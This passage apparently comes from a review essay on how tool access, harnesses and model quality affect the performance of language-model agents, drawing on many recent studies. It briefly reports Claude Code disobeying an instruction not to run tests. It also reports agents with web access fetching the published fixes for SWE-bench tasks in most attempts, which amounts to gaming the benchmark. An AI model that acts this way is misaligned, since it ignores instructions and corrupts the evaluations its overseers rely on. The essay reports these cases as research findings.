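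They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with tools and an identical copy without them, four times each. They counted a question as absorbed if the tool-trained model could answer it with the tools switched off and the copy trained without tools could not.

For computation-bound questions, the absorbed share peaked at about 19% and then fell to 14%. For questions that needed new information, it stayed at about 2%, which the researchers treat as noise. When they gave the model higher-resolution images for those questions, it absorbed almost as many as it had of the computation-bound ones. This is the most convincing part of the experiment, because the questions stayed the same and only the model's input changed.

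The 14% and 19% are probably a little too high. The count leaves out questions that only the copy trained without tools could answer, so some of the absorbed questions may have been answered correctly by luck. Luck also matters more when the model can nearly read a sign than when it cannot see the sign at all, so the true noise level for computation-bound questions is probably above 2%.

With ordinary training, the model therefore absorbed at most a fifth of what it could have, and then lost some of it. Cui and colleagues designed a method to help the model absorb more by withdrawing the tools gradually. Every call works at first, but the chance that a call works falls steadily to zero over the first 500 of 600 training steps. When a call doesn't work, the model has to write what it expects the tool to return and continue from there. The real tool still runs, but its output is hidden from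 the model, which earns a reward for matching it. Training also pulls the model's next-token probabilities towards those it would have had after seeing the real output.

This raised the absorbed share to 42%. Removing the tools abruptly at step 250 gave 27%, and penalizing the model for each call gave 13%. Without any tools, the finished model averaged 74.3% across three kinds of test, while the copy trained without tools averaged 70.8%. Agents that could still call tools did better on some tests with small text or tiny objects. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.2% with tools, and the Tool-to-Self model scored 81.2% without them.

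The three tools in this experiment, which read text, parsed charts and located objects, were neural networks, so the model was learning to imitate other models. Its imitations scored 0.783 out of 1 for similarity to the real outputs. That may be close enough to describe a chart, but it would not be close enough to replace a calculator, which is useful because it is exact.

A photograph also differs from most of the state that agents work with because it no longer changes. A larger image gives the model the missing detail, which it can then learn to use. Cui and colleagues didn't test changing state, but practice could not teach a model tomorrow's exchange rate. Zubić and colleagues' proof doesn't cover that case, because it requires a tool's replies to follow from the input and the commands. So for computation, access to a tool during training can partly turn into a better model, and it makes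 little sense to treat tool access and the model's ability as separate quantities, although they are separate for current state.

"Internalising" a tool sometimes means learning only how to use it. In *TInR*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to memorise the manuals of more than 2,000 tools, so that the prompt no longer had to include the manuals. The model still had to call the tools to complete tasks.

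### Learning when a call is worth making

Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives every tool call in a successful attempt the same credit, including calls that added nothing. This may be one reason the image agents that Guo and colleagues studied made so many calls that added little.

*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) describes CARL, a method that gives each step its own credit. A small extra network, the critic, estimates the model's chance of reaching the right answer. It does this before a call, after the result arrives and after the model has summarised the result. A step's credit is the change in that estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.3, rises to 0.6 after a good search and drops to 0.4 after a poor summary, and the model then answers correctly, for a final score of 1. The search gets +0.3, the summary −0.2 and the final answer +0.6. These add up to 0.7,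 the final score minus the starting estimate, so the method only redistributes the credit.

It made a 7-billion-parameter model much more selective. The table compares it with Search-R1 PPO, an earlier training method, on three sets of search questions. Questions count as answerable alone if the original model got them right at least once in five attempts without tools.

| | Search-R1 PPO | CARL |
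|---|---|---|
| Used a tool on questions answerable alone | 82.6% | 38.6% |
| Used a tool on the other questions | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy on questions answerable alone | 77.2% | 87.0% |

Both methods used the same search engine. On all questions in the three sets, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with CARL averaged 35.4%, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Search-R1 PPO averaged 35.5%. The methods differ in more than how they assign credit, but better training in tool use let the smaller model nearly match one with more than twice as many parameters. The search engine also affected scores, so a comparison that records only whether a model has search would miss the effects of both training and engine. Replacing the basic keyword search with a commercial service raised the larger CARL model's score on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need several facts, from 30.4% to 45.0%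 with no further training.

CARL didn't make the model dependent on tools. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 74.2% before training, and 91.4% on GSM8K's word problems, compared with 91.6%. Since its scores barely changed, the model apparently hadn't absorbed anything from the tools. By contrast, *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* reported a large drop when a model trained with Python lost access to it, so dependence seems to vary with the task and the training.

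Useless tool output lowered accuracy only modestly. Kumar and colleagues made the model call a tool on 200 questions it could already answer, then replaced the results. Accuracy was 85.5% with real results, 83.0% with empty ones, 79.5% with an irrelevant passage and 78.0% with garbage. They report no other model on this test, so CARL may not be the reason the drop was small. Garbage is also easier to dismiss than a plausible wrong answer, which the small models in *MemToC* usually copied.

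### Training a model not to remember

In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to look facts up instead of absorbing them. They first used software to insert lookups into Wikipedia text, so that a sentence giving Napoleon's birth date would contain a request for the date and the database's reply before the date itself. Training normally corrects a model's prediction of every token. Here it skipped the tokens in the reply, so the model learned to write the request and copy the date from the reply, with little pressure to memorise it.

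The database held 54.6 million facts, all taken from text that the ordinary comparison model also trained on. FactScore measures what share of the statements in generated biographies are supported by a trusted source. In T-REx, the model completes factual statements.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Limited memory, 382 million parameters | 31.9% | 58.1% |
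| The same limited memory model, database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, no database | 34.0% | 60.5% |

With its database, the small model came close to one 18 times larger, which is good evidence for the comparison claim on factual questions. It also matched the ordinary model on tests of general language understanding. Without the database it fell below the ordinary model, though its score of 38.5% on T-REx suggests that it had still memorised or could guess a lot. Its score without the tool is a poor measure of its quality, since Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept it from learning some of what an ordinary model learns. In exchange, anyone can correct or delete a fact by editing the database.

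Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, replaced the written request with a list of numbers taken from inside the model, which can represent more of the context. Their model has only 360 million parameters, but on a set of short factual questions it scored about as well as GPT-4o-mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. There is no reason to expect it to match either model on other tasks. *KARLA* (2026), which trains models to answer from a database the user already has, cites Houliston and colleagues' proof that lookup scales better than memory. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) keeps rarer knowledge in separate banks of learned parameters, which let small models match ordinary models twice their size.

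The most direct test of whether model quality and tool access are separate comes from Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and gave them searchable collections of text of different sizes. If the two were separate, a model's error could be written as

error = P(N, D) − g(R),

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the size of the searchable text. The same collection would then help every model equally. A formula in which the benefit also depends on the model predicted the results better:

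error = P(N, D) − C × N^(−δ) × (D/N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR),

leaving out the constants that set the units. The other letters are numbers fitted to the data. On seven of nine tests, the fits indicated that search raised the probability of the correct answer more for smaller models and for those with less training per parameter. For accuracy on multiple-choice questions the pattern mostly reversed, and larger, better-trained models gained more. A small model may give the right option a much higher probability than before and still prefer a wrong one. So search can look like a substitute for a better model or like something that needs one, depending on what the researchers measure.

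Singh and colleagues also let their larger models search text that the models had already trained on. This produced 72% to 92% of the gain from searching new text, so most of the benefit came from material the models had trained on but couldn't recall or use. Such material doesn't clearly fit either of Tool-to-Self's two categories, computation and missing information, because the model was trained on it but can't access it when answering a question. A larger model could have remembered more of it.

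## Coding agents with tools given, restricted or removed

A coding agent needs to read a project's current files, and it usually also needs to run programs and save changes. Tests can score the finished code automatically, so researchers have been able to remove these kinds of access one at a time.

### A form that fails on submit

Suppose a physiotherapy clinic's website has a form that sends appointments to an outside booking service through the service's API, the set of requests it accepts from other programs. When patients press Submit, nothing happens, so the clinic asks an agent to fix the problem. The steps in this invented example are typical.

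| What the agent does | What the tool supplies | What a model without it would have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the repository, the project's folder of code | The function that runs on Submit, which sends a name and a "date" | How the site works, where that function is and what it sends |
| Opens the page in a browser, fills in the form and presses Submit | The failure itself: the button turns grey and stays grey | Whether every entry fails or only some |
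| Reads the browser's error log and the network request | A script error about a missing booking number, and the service's reply, which rejects the request because it has no "start_time" | Which of a dozen common causes applies, such as an expired key |
| Looks up the current API documentation | "start_time" has replaced "date" and needs a time zone | The name and format of the new field |
| Sends a trial request to the API | A successful booking, with the booking number in a new place in the reply | Whether the documentation is right, and what a reply now looks like |
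| Edits the code | A changed file | Nothing, but a person has to make the change |
| Runs the tests | A pass | Whether the edit broke anything |

Most of this is information, but the trial request is also an action. On the live service it would book a real appointment, so the agent needs a test account. None of the steps involves a difficult calculation.

The script error alone would be misleading, since the booking number is missing only because the service rejected the request. A model that saw the error log but not the network reply might change the code to accept a missing number, and patients would then believe they had appointments when they didn't.

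Passing the final test run may not show that the form works, either. Projects often test against an imitation of an outside service to avoid making real bookings. If the imitation of the clinic's service still accepted "date", the tests passed even though the form was broken. A better check is to press Submit again in the browser. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a pair of agents that work this way. One edits a title on a web page, saves it, reloads the page and finds the old title. It reports the problem, with screenshots, to a second agent, which repairs the code. *WebWorld* (2026) points out that most defects in web code are visual or appear only when someone uses the page, and that no ready-made test suite covers them.

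If the clinic's owner pasted the function, the service's reply and the right page of documentation into a chat, a good model without tools would probably write a correct fix. But the owner would have to get more information when the first fix revealed that the booking number had moved.

### Putting the whole codebase in the prompt

A developer can also give a model the entire repository at the start, so it doesn't need to look anything up. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tried this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A repair counts as working if it passes tests that the model does not see.

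Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take two million tokens, enough for the full repository in only 21% of the tasks. After the researchers removed comments, test files and code in other languages, the repository fitted in 85%. For the rest, the model ranked the files by name and location, and software added them in that order until the limit was reached. The model then restated the relevant code, reasoned in steps and wrote the changes, without opening a file or running a command.

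The comparison systems were Agentless, which has a model find and repair the fault in fixed stages, and CodeAct, an agent that explores the repository freely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not fit a whole codebase in its context window, so Gemini 1.5 Pro read the code and chose six files for it.

| Model | Codebase in the prompt | Fixed stages (Agentless) | Exploring agent (CodeAct) |
|---|---|---|---|
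| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.6% (six files) | 45.2% | 58.0% |

Both Gemini models did better with the code in the prompt than when they explored it as agents, while Claude scored 9.4 points higher when it could explore. The 18.8% score is probably too low to be a fair comparison, because agent software often suits the models its developers had in mind. For example, Agentless scored only 11.0% with Gemini 1.5 Pro until Jiang and colleagues adapted it.

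The prompt method also made some use of tools, since the system produced eight repairs for each task and ran tests to help choose one. That selection doesn't seem to explain the newer model's result, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51% without it on a sample of 100 tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 32% on a sample of the same size.

These models needed access to the current state of the code, but ordinary software could supply it in advance, so they didn't have to fetch it themselves. Moving from Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro with the same method added 12.8 points, more than the gap between the prompt and Agentless for either model.

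How the model used the code mattered even more. On the 100-task sample, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 32% to 9% when the prompt no longer asked it to reason in steps. Leaving the comments in the code lowered the score from 32% to 27%. With prompts of a million tokens, the model solved 32% of tasks when the files it had to change came first and 26% when they came last.

Cost and codebase size are still good reasons to let agents explore. The prompt method cost about $2.60 per task, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct, although reusing a stored copy of the codebase could reduce the prompt method's cost to about $0.73. *ChainSWE* (2026) lists context windows of a million tokens for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while the codebases in SWE-bench Verified average about 1.4 million tokens even without comments.

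The method also depends on the repository not changing while the model works. A prompt prepared in advance for the clinic's form would contain the booking service's reply only if someone had already pressed Submit and copied the reply.

Public test problems may make tools look less useful than they are on private code, because a model that saw the repositories in training already has some of their state in its weights. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) examines whether models have learned to solve SWE-bench tasks or memorised them, and cites an OpenAI article on why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures the strongest models' coding ability. The same concern applies to the other SWE-bench results.

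### Repair without running the tests

Willison credited coding agents' progress in 2025 to their ability to run code and correct the errors. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took away most of that ability by telling agents not to run tests or project scripts and by not installing the libraries that the projects need. The agents could still search, read and edit files, so they kept their access to current state and their ability to act, and mainly lost the ability to check their work.

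They used 200 tasks, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-bench Lite, another selection from the same source.

| Agent and model | Tasks | No test runs | Unlimited test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 6% |
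| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13% | 14% |

For the two commercial agents, running tests raised the success rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points. In 21 of their 400 pairs of attempts, only the attempt with test runs succeeded, and in 16, only the attempt without them did. These results are roughly consistent with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4, so a small benefit remains possible. Claude Code also disobeyed the instruction not to run tests on some tasks. When the researchers blocked the commands instead, it solved 63 of the 100 Verified tasks, compared with 67 when it could run tests freely.

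The savings were much clearer. Without test runs, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and about half the time. Codex saved little.

The benefit was small partly because the agents rarely needed to run anything to find the fault. On tasks they solved in both conditions, the commercial agents edited at least one correct file more than 95% of the time even without test runs. More than half of their attempts involved a single edit.

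A more important reason is that the agents' checks often missed their mistakes. When Claude Code tested its repair but failed the task in both conditions, its chosen tests had passed at least once in 81% of cases. For Codex the figure was 100%. More tests like these would have added false confidence in the repairs.

Lin and colleagues also looked for a larger benefit from test runs on complicated bugs and didn't find one. On the 13 Verified tasks that required changes in four or more places, Claude Code solved six without test runs and three with them. Thirteen tasks are too few to show that testing hurts. The tasks are also well-described bugs in popular libraries, and the researchers expect running code to matter more for jobs such as speeding up a slow program, where the agent has to measure something.

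### When the test is wrong

A deterministic test gives the same result every time, even when it tests the wrong thing. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by giving one repair agent tests from different sources. The agent used Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, and could revise its repair up to five times but not change the test.

An example from Django, a popular web framework, shows how a good test helps. A function was supposed to reject a list passed as one of its inputs. The agent's first repair checked the input only if it was non-empty, so an empty list still got through. A separately written test tried an empty list and failed. The agent then changed the condition, and the test passed. An agent that had overlooked empty lists in the repair could easily have overlooked them again in its own test.

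| Source of the test | Tests that fail on the faulty code and pass on the official repair | Tasks the Qwen agent solved |
|---|---|---|
| No extra test | – | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own hidden tests | – | 69.4% |

The agent could run all of these tests, but the result ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 8.2. The gain came from checking, and its size depended on how well another model could work out the correct behaviour, which has to be specified before a tool of this kind can check anything.

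The results count against the comparison claim. GPT-5.6 solved 81.5% of the tasks without an extra test, while the Qwen agent solved 69.4% with the hidden tests. Training the Qwen agent to make better repairs raised its score without an extra test by 7.1 points, to 68.3%. Tests from the trained test writer added another 4.3 points, for a score of 72.6%.

Even GPT-5.6 gained from checking. Its score rose to 85.7% with its own tests and to 89.7% with the hidden tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, its own tests added only 0.7 points, while the hidden tests added 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest that problems in the Pro set involve more separate behaviours than one generated test covers. So better models still benefit from good checks, but they have trouble writing them.

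### One general tool or several special ones

Many coding agents have separate tools for searching, reading and editing files, though a command line can do all three. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared three arrangements: the usual set of tools, a command line with file reading but no special editing tools, and a single tool called execute_code that runs Python and shell commands. The study tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 93 computation tasks and 100 SWE-bench repairs, three times each.

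Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points between arrangements. Costs differed more:

| Task and agent | Cost with execute_code alone, compared with the cheaper alternative |
|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | 24.6% lower |
| Computation, Codex | 6.7% lower (could be chance) |
| Repairs, Claude Code | 14.4% higher (could be chance) |
| Repairs, Codex | 19.9% lower |

Claude Code produced about 40% more output on repairs when execute_code was its only tool, partly because it had to write a Python script for every edit. Codex saved money by combining several file lookups in one script and printing only the parts it needed.

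This sometimes supports giving agents fewer tools, but it doesn't show that they can do without tools, because every arrangement let the agent read state, run code and change files. An agent loses very little when its editing tool is removed if it can still write files another way.

Specialised tools seem to matter less with newer models. Yang and colleagues note that in the original test of SWE-agent, a 2024 agent, special file tools added 10.7 points over a plain command line. A later version, with about 100 lines of code and only a command line, solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified.

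### Looking at the page

Testing a web page and viewing it in a browser can provide quite different information. A test may show that a row of cards is in the wrong order, while the browser can show which style setting caused the problem.

Yang, Yang and Liu (2026), in *WatchPoint*, added this kind of diagnosis to a coding agent working on Web-Bench, which has 50 web projects with 20 tasks each. The tasks build on one another, and an agent that fails a task twice forfeits the rest of the project. After a first failure, the agent normally sees the test errors and tries again. With WatchPoint, two further steps come first:

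1. A second model writes a script that opens the page, clicks and types where necessary, and records facts such as an element's text or style settings.
2. Another script checks files, server replies and possible type errors, which are mismatches between the kind of data that code expects and the kind it gets.

The agent receives the recorded facts along with the test errors. On the projects where WatchPoint was active, an agent using the model MiniMax M2.7 fixed 38 of 66 failed tasks (57.6%), compared with 45.1% when it received test errors alone. The test errors already showed that something was wrong, so the improvement came from information about state, meaning what the page and its server were doing. With so few retries, however, chance could explain much of the difference. Over the whole benchmark, the pass rate rose only from 26.6% to 28.1%.

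On the benchmark's web form project, the agent completed one of 20 tasks without WatchPoint and five with it. Two graduate students also took WatchPoint's place, looking at the pages and typing comments for the agent. It completed five form tasks with one student's help and nine with the other's. Across the projects the students worked on, it fixed 44% of its failures with one student's comments and 62% with the other's. The less successful student sometimes gave vague feedback such as "I think it's fine". A person can supply the same information as a browser tool if they describe the fault precisely.

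Models also did better with plain facts than with another model's interpretation of them. In an earlier version, the model GLM-5 interpreted the browser's output before passing it on. GLM-5 invented a page title and several server errors, and the number of completed tasks in a calculator project fell from 11 to 4. Yang and colleagues fixed this by passing on the raw values.

Using a better coding model made a larger difference than adding WatchPoint's diagnosis. GLM-5, working from test errors alone, passed 44.5% of tasks, compared with 28.1% for MiniMax M2.7 with WatchPoint. Adding WatchPoint to GLM-5 lowered its score to 37.7%. Some scripts opened the wrong address and others identified the wrong part of the code as the cause, which may explain the drop, but it is also within the normal variation between runs.

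Desktop programs give a clearer view of what each kind of feedback adds. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding with Eyes*, asked models to build 984 programs from screenshots and written instructions. A script then clicked through each program and compared it with the originals. All four arrangements below used Gemini 3 Flash:

| What the model could do | Programs that passed | Programs that failed to start |
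|---|---|---|
| Write the program once | 21.68% | 25.20% |
| Revise it, using code and text output | 24.79% | 3.25% |
| Also operate the program and look at the screen | 27.64% | 5.28% |
| Also see a screenshot of each fault while repairing it | 28.29% | 4.47% |

Text output eliminated most failures to start, but the pass rate rose by only about three points. A program that starts can still have a button that does nothing, which can be discovered only by pressing it. Operating the interface, which involved both acting and checking, added another 2.85 points. The extra screenshot added 0.65 points, though it improved the programs' appearance more noticeably.

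With all this help, Gemini 3 Flash scored 28.29%, slightly above the 26.99% GPT-5.2 scored when it wrote each program only once. This gives the comparison claim a little support. But Gemini 3 Flash, normally the cheaper model, cost more here, at about 21 cents per program compared with 17 cents for GPT-5.2.

### Outdated and invented functions

The clinic's form broke because an outside service had changed. A model can cause the same fault by writing code from memory for an old version, or by inventing a plausible-sounding function or package.

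Running the code catches many of these errors. In Python, calling a function that a library doesn't have usually produces an AttributeError, and importing a package that isn't installed produces a ModuleNotFoundError. Lin and colleagues found both among the most common exceptions in a collection of 7,745 public agent runs. A ModuleNotFoundError doesn't prove that the model invented the package, since the package may be real but not installed. A successful installation doesn't prove that the package is the right one either, because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models tend to invent.

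An outdated call to a function is harder to catch if the function still exists. If a new version changes a default setting or the unit of a result, the code runs without an error but gives a different answer. A test catches this only if somebody has specified the right answer, so the agent needs current information before it can check its work.

Documentation can supply that information, but it has to match the version in use. The newest documentation may describe a function that the project's older library lacks. An agent with access to the project can check the installed version and read the library's code, which is a better guide than a general web search. For an outside service like the clinic's, whose code the agent can't see, it can send a trial request instead.

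The model must also use what it finds. The small models in *MemToC* usually adopted a correct tool result when their memory was wrong, so up-to-date documentation would probably override most outdated memories. But updating every use of a changed function in a program is harder than copying a fact.

The SWE-bench experiments can't show how much documentation helps. Their tasks mostly involve repairing a library, and the agent can read the library's current functions in the repository. An application that relies on ten outside services depends on much more state outside its repository. Removing web access would probably hurt an agent working on such an application more than one in Lin and colleagues' tests.

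### Clicking or calling

An agent can often carry out a fix in several ways. For example, it may be able to install a code editor extension through the menus or by calling a tool that installs it directly. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 361 everyday computer tasks in programs such as spreadsheets, web browsers and code editors.

In the first condition, the models could only look at the screen, click, type and scroll. In the second, they could also call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. The researchers prepared 158 tools, but at each step the model saw only those relevant to the program it was using. The table gives success rates with up to 50 steps per task.

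| Model | Screen control only | Screen control and tools |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% |

Both groups could already act, but the tools made actions shorter and more reliable because one call replaces several clicks that could each go wrong. Gemini's average fell from about 40 steps per task to 30.

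The models that were worst at operating a screen gained the most from the tools. The tools reduced Claude's lead over Gemini from 26.8 points to 16.1, but Claude without them still did much better than Gemini with them. On these tasks, skill with ordinary menus mattered more than having the shortcuts the tools provided. All four models date from 2025, and later ones may need the shortcuts less.

The test may also overstate how useful the tools are. Jia and colleagues made 72 of their original candidate tools by having o3 write code to solve the benchmark's own tasks and converting the successful solutions. Reviewers removed any that fitted only one task, but the remaining tools may still suit the tasks better than those an ordinary user would have installed.

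More tools did not always help. With a limit of 15 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 20.5% of the tasks when its prompts listed only the relevant tools, and 15.5% when every prompt listed all 158. The researchers think the long list made the model less likely to call any of them. Shuffling the descriptions in the shorter lists changed the score by 2.2 points, so part of the five-point drop may be chance. Even with the full list, Gemini completed about twice as many tasks as it did with screen control alone (7.4%).

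## Changing the harness or changing the model

The same model can score very differently in two harnesses, and people who think tools matter more than models often cite such gaps. Harnesses differ in more than their tools, so these gaps don't measure the effect of tools alone. But comparing them with the gaps between models gives a rough test of whether tools matter more.

### Large gaps with the same model

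*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites two of the largest gaps, 23.8 points across six harnesses running the same models and 27.4 points across five harnesses running one model. Both figures come from early versions of studies that have since grown.

The first was *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026). It now covers seven harnesses and ten models on 274 general work tasks, such as updating business records and repairing programs, and gives partial credit for unfinished work. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by between 5.0 and 9.5 points out of 100. The exception, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in a harness called OpenCode and 25.9 in one called Goose.

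The 39-point gap arose partly because Qwen kept requesting a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models read the files through Goose's command line. But these requests occurred in only 33 of the 261 attempts the researchers inspected, so they can't explain most of the gap. In some other attempts, Qwen settled the main decisions and then kept reconsidering the details without writing a plan.

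The second study, *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), has agents repair 350 real software bugs. It now tests seven harnesses with three models, three times each. The harness GenericAgent came last with every model. The final column leaves out GenericAgent and another harness derived from it, which roughly halves the gaps.

| Model | Best harness | Worst harness | Gap (points) | Gap without GenericAgent and its offshoot |
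|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 62.8% | 38.5% | 24.3 | 10.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 73.1% | 62.9% | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.7% | 71.5% | 10.2 | 5.6 |

DeepSeek in its worst harness beat Qwen in its best, which counts against the comparison claim. But GLM in its best harness slightly beat DeepSeek in its worst, which supports the claim.

The way one harness was connected to the test made a much larger difference. GLM 5.1 in the OpenClaw harness solved 19.3% of the tasks with a minimal connection and 71.2% with a full one. With the minimal connection, the model had to write its repair as a patch, a text in a strict format that lists the changed lines and their positions. One wrong line number can make a patch unusable, and the testing software could not apply 69.1% of the patches. With the full connection, the model edited the files through tools, and software produced the patch.

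In the remaining 31% of attempts, the model solved about 62% of the tasks. Those bugs may have been easier than average, but the figure is close enough to 71.2% to suggest that the model could already work out most of the repairs. It lacked a reliable way to carry them out.

Gaps of 5 to 10 points between working harnesses are common elsewhere. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of business tasks, the median gap across five harnesses was 8.6 points.

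### How much changes when nothing changes

Many of these comparisons ran each combination of model and harness only once. A rerun can also change the score, because a small chance difference early on can lead an agent to a different repair. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that ran each of several agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same agent were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

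A simple calculation shows how much chance can do. Suppose that a share f of the tasks changes outcome between two runs, from pass to fail or the reverse, and that each change is equally likely to go either way. With n tasks, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

√(f / n).

If 13% of task outcomes change between two harnesses, the standard error of the difference in their scores is 5.4 points on a test of 45 tasks and 1.7 points on a test of 445. A five-point gap on the smaller test is therefore ordinary even if the harnesses are equally good.

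Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied one task in much more depth. Six combinations of agent and model each tried 52 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Results from repeated runs of the same combination typically varied more than the six averages differed from one another. The researchers estimate that telling the agents apart would take between 39 and 113 runs of each.

Chance can also hide the effect of a better model. A larger model clearly did better on average than a smaller one from the same family, but the smaller model would have done better in 28% of comparisons between single runs.

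### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. They repeated many of the runs with nothing changed and used these reruns as a baseline for comparison. Claude Code and OpenCode have separate tools for reading and editing files, long instructions, and software that shortens the conversation when it grows too long. The third, mini-SWE-agent, is the later version of SWE-agent that has only a command line, and does not shorten the conversation. None of the agents could use the internet.

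The table gives the number of tasks solved out of the 45 hardest, each of which would take a person at least an hour. Cells with several numbers show results from repeated runs.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
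| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

In the table, changing the harness changes a model's score by a few tasks, and no harness is consistently ahead. Scores under each harness roughly triple from the weakest model to the strongest.

The median share of these tasks whose outcome changed was 13% after a rerun, 13% after changing the harness, and 26% after changing the model. Two runs of the same model also edited about the same files, whether or not the harness was the same, while runs of different models had less overlap in the files they edited.

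The matching 13% figures are weaker evidence than they look, because one harness could reliably solve two or three more tasks per hundred than another without noticeably affecting the share of outcomes that change. The 26% figure also depends on which models are compared, and would be lower for seven models of similar ability.

The other 445 tasks that Liu and Han could score give better evidence. Four of the models attempted them, and the average difference in pass rate between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2), so Claude Code's extra tools and instructions made almost no difference on average. The results for individual models are less precise, but eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses were within five points.

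The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash varied enough between runs that a single run could easily have led to a different conclusion. In its first run on these tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

### Pairings that worked unusually well or badly

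Some of the differences were too large to dismiss as chance. On the 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response, which Qwen sometimes reached while still writing reasoning text. Claude Code nearly always prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended that way, and 33 failed.

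Liu and Han tested this explanation on 73 affected tasks by raising OpenCode's limit. The number of successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits the explanation but could be due to chance. It was even less clear whether adding Claude Code's prompt to OpenCode helped, partly because the responses that hit the limit varied from run to run.

OpenCode did unusually well with another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model solved 27 of the hardest tasks in each of two runs with OpenCode, compared with 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent. On the larger set of tasks, OpenCode's lead was less than two points. A developer who tested only one of these models could conclude that OpenCode is the best harness or the worst, depending on the model.

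### Taking away one tool at a time

Liu and Han also removed parts of Claude Code while running Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hardest tasks:

| Version of Claude Code | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, three runs | 36, 35, 35 |
| No file-editing tools, two runs | 36, 37 |
| No command line | 34 |
| A release one year older | 34 |

None of these changes made a detectable difference, although 45 tasks are too few to rule out a modest one. The result without a command line agrees with Lin, Zhu and colleagues' finding that agents performed almost as well when they couldn't run tests.

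As in Yang, Yu and Desell's experiment, each version still left the model another way to read and change files.

A year of development had also improved accuracy very little here. Liu and Han cite a similar result from another group, which tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with the same model and found no significant gain in score, while token use nearly doubled.

### When the answer is on the web

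Liu and Han allowed internet access in some early runs and discarded those results. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified and their official fixes are public. In 312 of 439 attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models (71%), the agent fetched the published fix. Of those attempts, 96% passed, compared with 71% of attempts that never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts.

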